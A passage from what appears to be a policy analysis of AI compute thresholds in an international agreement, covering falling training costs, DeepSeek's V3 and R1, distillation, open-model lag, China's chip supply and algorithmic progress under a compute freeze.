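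Text prediction can also improve faster than capability. METR estimated that OpenAI's models had improved at predicting text four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Measures of their capability did not accelerate by nearly as much, and researchers disagree about why. A sudden gain in one kind of efficiency may therefore do less than its size suggests to help a state reach the capability it wants.

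Kaplan's account seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues, who found that compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. But their data end in March 2025, and Kaplan could see his company's private methods. The Rosetta Stone study falls between the two. Frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year on its scale, and better methods would have added about 0.3 of that without any increase in compute. If outsiders overestimated how fast training compute was growing, both studies may have attributed to compute some progress that came from better methods.

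The disclosure gives an amount of compute, not a yearly rate, so it can't settle the dispute over catch-up, but it casts doubt on some of the data. If researchers overestimated the compute behind the first models to reach a given score, the compute needed to reach that score has fallen more slowly than they thought, and if they overestimated it for later models, it has fallen faster.

Some readers saw the news as a setback for agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that the figure includes post-training and worried that clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. He guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and that newer methods would reduce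 this to 10^26.

Even 10^26 operations is a hundred times the limit of 10^24 in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Chip prices don't affect that gap, because the limit is set in operations. If the compute needed for a fixed capability fell threefold each year, a model that now takes 10^26 operations would fit under the limit after 4.2 years, or after 20 months if it fell 16-fold each year.

A newcomer would probably start out less efficient than Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors do, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, the company has recommended that laws on large developers apply from 10^25 operations. It had earlier supported a threshold of 10^26, which would miss some capable models.

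### From one billion dollars to ten million

Suppose that a training run costs $1 billion today and that a dollar buys 1.4 times more computation each year. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of *a* each year, the cost will reach $10 million, a hundredth of the original, after

years = ln 100 ÷ ln(1.4 × *a*)

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*a*) | Source of the estimate | Cost after one year | Time to reach $10 million |
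|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2024 study of pre-training, 2012–2023 | $238 million | 3.2 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, frontier models without distillation | $119 million | 2.2 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median for catch-up, 2023–2025 | $45 million | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average for catch-up, 2023–2025 | $12 million | 1.0 year |

The highest rate is twenty times the lowest but shortens the wait by only a factor of three, because the reductions compound. The uncertainty within each study is larger than the differences between the studies' central estimates. The Rosetta Stone range of 1 to 50 gives waits from 13.7 years down to 13 months, and MIRI's range of 2 to 200 gives waits from four and a half years down to ten months. The calculation covers only the final training run, as does the low training cost that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model.

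In the earlier model of a state that has accepted a lump sum, raising *a* from 3 to 60 moves the best time to renege from three years after signing to about 15 months after. The value of the option to renege rises only from 66.5 to 74.4.

A faster decline in costs weakens the argument that a moving frontier protects an agreement. In the example where the capability's value halved each year and penalties were 20, a state could never gain by reneging if its costs fell threefold a year, but it could at the higher rates.

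| Yearly fall in compute needed | Yearly fall in cost, with better chips | Greatest gain from reneging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 times | −6 |
| 6 times | 8.4 times | 8 |
| 16 times | 22.4 times | 21 |
| 60 times | 84 times | 33 |

At a factor of six or more, the capability becomes affordable while it is still worth having. The table probably exaggerates the danger, because faster progress in algorithms would usually also move the frontier faster, making old capabilities lose value sooner. Savings from copying are an exception. If a follower distils a leader's model, the old capability becomes cheaper for the follower without moving the frontier. High catch-up rates therefore threaten an agreement more than equally rapid progress by the leaders.

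### Which rate a government would face

A state with no experience of training large models should expect a rate near the bottom of the range. The teams that set efficiency records are among the most skilled in the world, and a beginner could not match them by reading their papers. Mertens and colleagues measured shared progress of a factor of 7.5 over 29 months, or about 2.3 a year, which is a rough guide to what a beginner could use. With better chips as well, the cost of the billion-dollar run would take almost four years to fall to $10 million at that rate, compared with 3.2 years at a factor of three.

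A state with an established laboratory could do much better, because it would already have people able to reproduce a new method from a partial description. If leading companies kept their methods secret and stopped others from training on their models' output, a factor of about six would be a reasonable estimate, and the cost of the run would fall to $10 million after 26 months. If the laboratory could learn freely from stronger models, a factor of 16 would be more realistic, and the cost would fall to $10 million after 18 months. A cautious payer should also check whether its payment schedule would still work at a factor of 60, although the evidence for that rate is weaker.

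A government that only runs downloaded models pays only for inference. The 13-fold yearly fall in prices is a poor guide to this cost because it partly reflects competition between companies, and a government running a model on its own chips would not get their discounts. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for downloadable models is a better guide: a yearly fall by a factor of three from algorithms and about 1.4 from hardware, or roughly fourfold in total.

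Such a government may not need many chips. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. One card is far below the 16-chip threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so inspectors would have no reason to look for it. The government's access to a given capability would depend mainly on whether anyone had published a model that had it.

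## How quickly followers catch up, and what DeepSeek showed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best one OpenAI then offered. DeepSeek had built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and said V3's final training run cost less than $6 million. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI needed as many chips as they had assumed. If a follower can come that close for so little money, a state that has renounced frontier AI may be able to do the same. How likely that is depends on what DeepSeek already had when it started.

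### What V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimated the cost of the final training run by multiplying the chip-hours used by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek later disclosed the cost of the additional training for R1 in a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

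| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and experiments from the V3 figures, and the R1 figures leave out trials with a smaller model. The company also needed the chips themselves. Training V3 took 2,048 of them for just under two months, and that many H100s would cost $64 million at the price in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history, about ninety times the cost it reported for V3.

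### How DeepSeek saved computation

The largest saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network and uses only 37 billion parameters to process it. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

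A model of the same size that used all its parameters every time would have needed 18 times as many, though it would probably have performed better.

DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which is faster and takes less memory. Its engineers arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data, which partly made up for the H800's slow connections. Latent attention, another method, compresses the data a model stores about the text it has processed so far, which makes the model cheaper to run.

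R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning. For each question in mathematics or programming, the model wrote 16 answers and a program checked them. DeepSeek scored each answer against the others in its group:

score = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by having it answer each question sixteen times and scoring each answer by how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the group's average. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the sixteen are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. An older method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the rewards, so DeepSeek saved the cost of training one. This training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%.

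The finished R1 scored 79.8% on that competition, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. It was somewhat weaker than o1 on PhD-level science questions (71.5% versus 75.7%) and much weaker at recalling facts (30.1% versus 47.0%).

### Two readings of the result

Some researchers took DeepSeek's V3 as proof that reaching the frontier had become cheap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed no better but took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, eleven times as many as V3, on better chips. The paper concludes that export controls can't completely prevent a country from developing models near the frontier. If that is right, a payer should assume that a determined government could do what DeepSeek did.

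Others thought DeepSeek was a well-equipped laboratory whose results were about what one would expect at that date. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas for training compute to V3's size and data. The result was about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported, so V3 took about as much compute as was usual for a model of its size. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, but considers many claims about how cheap R1 was to be overstated.

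The estimated rate at which training compute requirements fell depends heavily on which model V3 is compared with. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3 and used about six times as much training compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. That corresponds to a nearly threefold reduction a year, an ordinary rate, although V3 was also the better model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out only six months before V3 and may have used eight times as much compute, which would imply a reduction of more than fiftyfold a year. But the compute figure for Claude is a guess, and Kaplan has since said that outsiders usually overestimated Anthropic's training compute.

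Josephson (2025) adds in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale. A laboratory with only a few chips might have tested them and seen little benefit. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

The second reading fits the evidence better, since DeepSeek had the chips, the staff and several earlier models to learn from. But it should reassure a payer only a little, because a model on the ordinary cost curve still gets cheaper every year. A state with a laboratory like DeepSeek's has also already paid for most of the learning, so reneging would cost it closer to the $6 million than to the $500 million.

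### DeepSeek after R1

DeepSeek kept improving its models in 2025 with almost the same amount of training compute. The scores below are from Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Model | Release | Estimated operations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 |
| R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 141.8 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 138.5 |
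| V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 144.6 |

V3.2 used about a quarter more computation than the updated V3 and scored eight points higher, so most of the improvement must have come from better methods and data. Every model in the table exceeds the limit of 10^24 in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but only by a factor of three or four.

The investor Tunguz (2026) wrote that DeepSeek's V4 was due to leave its preview stage in mid-July 2026, and that its cheapest version cost about 90% less to use than OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised its prices in August, charging 2.3 to 4.6 times as much for the text its models produce. This was the first such increase for an open model. By then, the best downloadable model came from another Chinese company, Moonshot.

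### The lag in 2026

A common way to measure how far behind a follower is is to take its newest model and find how long ago the leader first performed as well. Raschka did this for downloadable models in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), using an index from Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out. Llama 3.1-405B had been 71 days behind in 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026.

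When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind the frontier. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, although neither its score nor the date the frontier had reached that score had changed. This kind of lag grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

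Other estimates use different tests. Mozilla found that closed models could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could, a lead of 4.4 months. Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*) and Britain's AI Security Institute (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026) have both studied how well models find and exploit software flaws.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
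|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and proprietary models, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Downloadable and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Downloadable and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Semafor | Downloadable and closed models, cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Downloadable and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

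The trend in the lag is less clear than its size. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras, according to whether progress came mainly from size, reasoning or the ability to act as agents. It finds that a closed model jumps ahead at the start of each era, and that open models catch up in half the time they took in the era before. But Epoch AI found that the average lag had widened slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in early 2026. A gap that opens suddenly and then closes could produce both results.

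### Why the true gap may be larger

These studies measure the lag from the day a leader released a model, but the leader may have had the model for some time by then. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's V3.2 outscored every American model released before o3, and it came out about seven and a half months after o3's release. Measured from the announcement, the lag was more than eleven months, though OpenAI may have changed the model before releasing it. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

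Test scores can also overstate how far a follower has caught up, especially if developers who train on a stronger model's outputs are more likely to tune their models for well-known tests, as Epoch AI suspects. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses a less common test, WeirdML, on which R1 did not fully catch up with the leading closed models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, hardly anyone used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the downloadable models of mid-2026 could do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

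An average can also hide large differences between skills. Mozilla found Kimi K3 ahead of its closed rivals in designing websites, but 92 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5 in professional knowledge work on a chess-style rating scale. That gap means judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. When models had to find several facts in a very long text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41%.

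scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, from a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. All the lags in the table are backward-looking, which makes them difficult to apply to an agreement. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 in December 2026, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Nobody can yet measure how long Moonshot will take to reach 368.

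The figures for downloadable models overstate China's lag in one respect. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed, so the strongest Chinese model at a given moment may not be downloadable.

### Research and copying

Epoch AI's essay considers three ways a laboratory with a tenth of a leader's compute might make up the difference. The first is better research. Scarcity gives a small laboratory a reason to try risky ideas that save computation, such as DeepSeek's latent attention and its scoring method for reinforcement learning. But testing ideas also takes computation, and AI companies use most of their computing budgets for experiments. Leaders can also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. The essay therefore concludes that leaders will probably make more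 of the important discoveries, as they did with reasoning models.

The second way is to copy the leader's methods. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release and before the company had published the details. The team's model was 80% accurate, compared with 90% for the original, and used about half as much compute. After OpenAI released o1, several laboratories built reasoning models within months.

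Copying takes time, however. A follower that learned a new method on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would advance in the meantime. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu spend more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has evidently not eliminated their research costs. Leaders can also learn from followers, especially from those that publish their models. Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold difference in compute.

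### Training on a leader's answers

Distillation helps followers more than leaders, and DeepSeek's experiments show how little computation it can take. The company used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning models, to train several smaller models that Alibaba had published. The examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained the smaller models on them two or three times. The last column below gives the computation for three passes, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

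| Model | Mathematics competition | PhD-level science | Operations for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% | – |
| 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% | 2.5 × 10^21 |
| 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 5 × 10^20 |
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 1 × 10^20 |

Sixteen H100s, the number that the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could train the largest of these in less than five days at 40% of top speed. The run would also be well below the 10^22 operations at which inspectors would have to approve it. An agreement could hardly prevent this kind of training by counting computation, so it would have to limit access to the stronger model instead.

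The results also show the limits of distillation. Smaller models score lower, and the tests cover subjects that suit R1's training. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of skills, distillation cuts the compute a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. The follower would still have to do its own reinforcement learning to do well at a wide variety of tasks. A leader could also keep its best model to itself or sell it only to selected customers.

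How much Chinese companies have benefited from distillation is disputed. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers without permission. MiniMax allegedly had at least ten million exchanges with Claude, which could have yielded 100 billion tokens, over twenty times as many as in DeepSeek's experiment. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pre-training. A company could therefore have learned something from a leading competitor's outputs without intending to.

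### China's shortage of chips

The remaining source of catch-up is hardware, where the gap is much wider than in test scores. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, cost $6.4 billion and will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

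Huawei can't easily catch up with Nvidia because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia will also get nearly three times as much computation as Huawei from each unit of memory in 2026, and nine times as much in 2028. Multiplying the two advantages suggests that Nvidia's output will be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

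Chinese companies also rent computers abroad, which American export law does not prohibit, and some obtain smuggled chips. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that looser export rules would matter far more to China's supply of computing power than domestic production. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 at the earliest.

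The chip shortage limits what China can do at the frontier, but it hardly limits China's ability to reach a fixed level of capability. If Huawei's chips at Horinger ran at 40% of their combined top speed, they could repeat V3's training in about 30 hours. A run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would take about five weeks. Chinese laboratories have too few chips to run as many experiments as their American rivals or serve as many customers, but a government that wanted one model of a known kind would not face the same constraint. It may not even need foreign chips, if Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips is true. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

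### Anthropic's case for tighter controls

Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from restrictions on them. Its paper *2028* (2026) argues that they have stayed close because of talented staff, evasion of export controls, and large-scale distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It cites American prosecutors, who charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, and reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned chips. Anthropic believes the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they stopped both the evasion and the distillation.

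Liang and other Chinese executives, whose interests are opposed to Anthropic's, support part of this case by saying that they lack chips. Epoch AI independently expects export controls to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years. Anthropic's projected lead is harder to assess. It is roughly two to three times the average since 2023, and the company does not show how it arrived at the figure. Anthropic also cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's figures imply a much smaller share that rises over time, so the two sources agree that the gap in computing power is large but disagree about whether it is widening.

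If Anthropic is right, part of what looks like a follower's own ability depends on access that others could withdraw. A payer that estimated a state's catch-up time from the lags of 2026 would then underestimate it. If DeepSeek's account is more accurate, tighter controls would slow followers less than Anthropic expects.

### A state with no laboratory

Most governments have nothing like DeepSeek's staff or hardware. The Swiss model Apertus shows what a public project can do. A consortium trained it on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, the 70-billion-parameter version took about six million hours on H200 chips. That is more than twice what V3 needed, on chips with more memory. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $12 million. Switzerland already had the supercomputers and strong universities,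 so a country without them would have to spend much more.

Adapting someone else's published model is far cheaper. The developers of SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, trained a downloadable Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a further 200 billion tokens. This took about 76,000 chip hours, or roughly $150,000 at the same price per chip hour. It needed around 8 × 10^22 operations, just within the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for further training of existing models.

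A government may not need to train its own AI model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a downloadable Chinese model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A state could acquire that ability by downloading the model, without breaking a promise not to develop AI, and it could remove any safeguards the developer had built in.

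A follower would still need people and computers to run the model. In Mozilla's survey, developers brought open models into regular use less often than closed ones, a gap of 12 percentage points that Mozilla attributes to inadequate tools. The model must also fit in the chips' memory, which sets a minimum number of chips. At one byte per parameter, R1 fits on nine H100s, within the unmonitored limit of 16. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 35, though compression could roughly halve that. Limits on hardware could therefore prevent unmonitored users from running some of the largest models, even after their weights were public.

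A free download reduces what such a state gives up by agreeing not to develop its own model. In the earlier example, with a value of 100 and penalties of 20, suppose a downloadable model provided 80 of the 100. Developing its own would then add at most 20, so the state would never gain by breaking the agreement, however cheap training became. If the download provided only 50, the state could eventually gain up to 30 as training costs fell. A payer could therefore offer less to a state that is content with published models than to one that needs the best model or its own supply.

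But a few companies decide what to publish, and they change their minds. Meta championed open models in 2024 and has since hesitated to release its best ones, while Baidu began publishing its models after R1's success. If the companies stopped publishing while the best models kept improving, a government's downloaded copy would fall further behind every month, and the option it had given up would become valuable again. If an agreement halted the leaders too, the last published models would stay about four months of progress behind the world's best for as long as everyone complied.

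## Whether costs would keep falling under an agreement

Researchers measured how fast AI gets cheaper during an open race, when companies were buying more chips each year, running more experiments and releasing stronger models for others to copy. An agreement could end all of that. Costs might then fall much more slowly, unless small experiments, existing AI models and better chips were enough to maintain the pace.

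### Methods that work best at large scale

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues measured a threefold yearly gain in the efficiency of training methods, which implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the inventions responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with and without individual improvements and compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than half. The total gain was less than 100-fold, even with published estimates for methods they did not test.

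Most of the missing gain appeared when Gundlach and colleagues compared models of different sizes. Before 2017, developers often built language models with the LSTM design, which reads a text one token at a time. Its successor, the transformer, relates all the tokens to one another at once, so many processors can share the work. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The team extended this trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated a factor of 352. In 2022, developers learned that they had been training large models on too little text, and correcting this added a factor of 3.7.

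These two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had credited the transformer with only about 20%. If the newer account is right, costs fall in jumps. If a state signed an agreement just before an invention like the transformer, its option to break the agreement would become far cheaper. If it signed just afterwards, the cost might change little for years.

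Some of the measured progress would also end as soon as training runs stopped growing. When developers train the same mixture-of-experts transformer design with more compute each year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. Comparisons of new models with LSTMs will therefore show rapid progress even if invention has stopped.

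Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers could not use some methods fully and might overlook others that show little benefit in small experiments. In tiny training runs of 10^16 operations, better algorithms may have saved only a factor of 20 in ten years, compared with 32 from better chips. The evidence for large runs is weaker, because the biggest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and a small error in the trend would change the figure of 352 considerably. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything invented since 2023.

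In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) argues that scale matters much less for AI companies' own estimates, because the companies probably compare each model with the previous year's methods. In an invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. If it had instead used the new methods with the old budget of 10^25, the old methods might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain.

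With these numbers, freezing the size of training runs would reduce a year's progress only from 3.3 to 2.5. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure progress, and the example assumes the new methods already exist, though the company needed compute to find them. An agreement might also cut training runs far below their current size, and methods designed for large runs would then lose more of their advantage.

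*Rethinking LLM Advancement* calls methods of this kind "compute-dependent" and distinguishes them from "compute-independent" methods, which help at every scale, such as FlashAttention, a faster way to carry out the transformer's central calculation. The researchers tested both kinds on two sizes of nanoGPT, a small open model. Together, the compute-independent methods reduced the compute needed by up to a factor of 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and had little net effect on the larger one. The experiments are too small to show how much limits on hardware would slow progress.

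### If research compute stopped growing

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to estimate the slowdown. They measure capability by METR's length of task and assume that it depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of current methods, *A*. Efficiency improves through experiments:

yearly increase in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

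Here *E* is the compute spent on experiments, λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If *E* grows exponentially, *A* eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The growth rate of capability is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of capability.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI systems within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Systems in each family shared methods but differed in training compute. A single trend explained 91% of the variation in task length within the families. This supports the assumed link between training compute and capability but doesn't test the equation for research. Whitfill and colleagues also applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute grows more slowly from about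 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Task lengths have since grown faster than the forecast assumed, so both dates are probably too late, but a slowdown in compute could still cause a delay.

The equation can also describe a freeze in which *E* stays constant. Suppose that β = 1 and that efficiency was tripling each year before the freeze. It then rises by the same amount each year instead of multiplying:

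*A* = 1 + 1.10*t*

The table applies this to the billion-dollar training run from the earlier examples, assuming chips still improve by a factor of 1.4 a year.

| Years after the freeze | Cost if the race continued | Cost with experiments frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $238 million | $340 million |
| 3 | $13.5 million | $85 million |
| 5 | $0.8 million | $29 million |
| 10 | under $1,000 | $2.9 million |

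With the freeze, the cost reaches $10 million after 7.2 years instead of 3.2. It would take 5.5 years with β = 0.5 and 9.2 years with β = 2. The freeze has little effect at first, so a payer that judged it by the first year might think it had failed.

### What researchers could invent with a few chips

An agreement might reduce research compute instead of freezing it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate how many operations its experiments took and how fast the hardware was. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

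A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, which researchers could check without training a model. Some of these still needed many chips. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across machines, needed hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

If half of the innovations were lost and all were equally valuable, the yearly saving would shrink from a factor of 3 to a factor of √3, or about 1.7. With chips also improving, the cost of the billion-dollar run would then fall to $10 million in 5.2 years. But Barnett's count doesn't measure how valuable each innovation was, and Gundlach and colleagues found that a few inventions produced most of the gain.

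The transformer, the most important of those methods, would easily have been allowed under the cap. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations, on eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. So a method whose benefits depend on scale can still be invented at a small scale. Developers with much larger budgets later showed how valuable the transformer was, which they might not have been able to do under a cap.

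Barnett's method misses several parts of research. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and other researchers often have to repeat a successful one at larger scale before a developer will rely on it. The count also leaves out post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully and look for ideas that need less compute.

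The computing requirements for innovations are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew 2.5-fold a year. Across the whole list, the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1-fold a year. If both trends continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, so a cap of eight chips might block much more than half of future innovations. But the growth may partly reflect researchers having more chips to use.

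### Savings that depend on stronger models

Followers have also saved compute by learning from the leaders' models, a method called distillation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 post whose author disclaims expertise in training language models, argues that distillation from better and better large models is the main reason a given quality of answer has become cheaper. If nobody trained better large models, small models could still get closer to the best existing one, but the gains would shrink as they did.

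The post also considers the cost of matching GPT-2, which fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in 2026. It guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5, and engineering for particular hardware 2.5. By these guesses, everything except cheaper hardware reduced the cost by a factor of 100, or about 1.9 per year. Engineering gains are limited, since a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. Anyone who already had the better data could keep using it.

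MIRI's catch-up rate of 16-fold a year therefore probably could not last if the leaders stopped. A follower could still copy methods it had not yet learned, and its costs might fall quickly until it was as efficient as the leaders had been. After that, it would have to make its own discoveries.

### Research by existing models

A pause in training would leave in place models that can already do much of the work of AI research. METR tried to measure how much such models help in its assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the company's capability scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and was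 confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR's estimate of the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output by much more, because better methods are only one source of progress and labour is only one of the things needed to find them. Cotra estimates that researchers may be getting ten times as much done, close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff informally report. Kwa (2026) derives a lower bound from the amount of code Anthropic's staff merged per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021–2024. This implies that their output more than doubled if the code was of similar quality.

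AI may deserve less of the credit than METR gives it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute for their experiments. Including that growth reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

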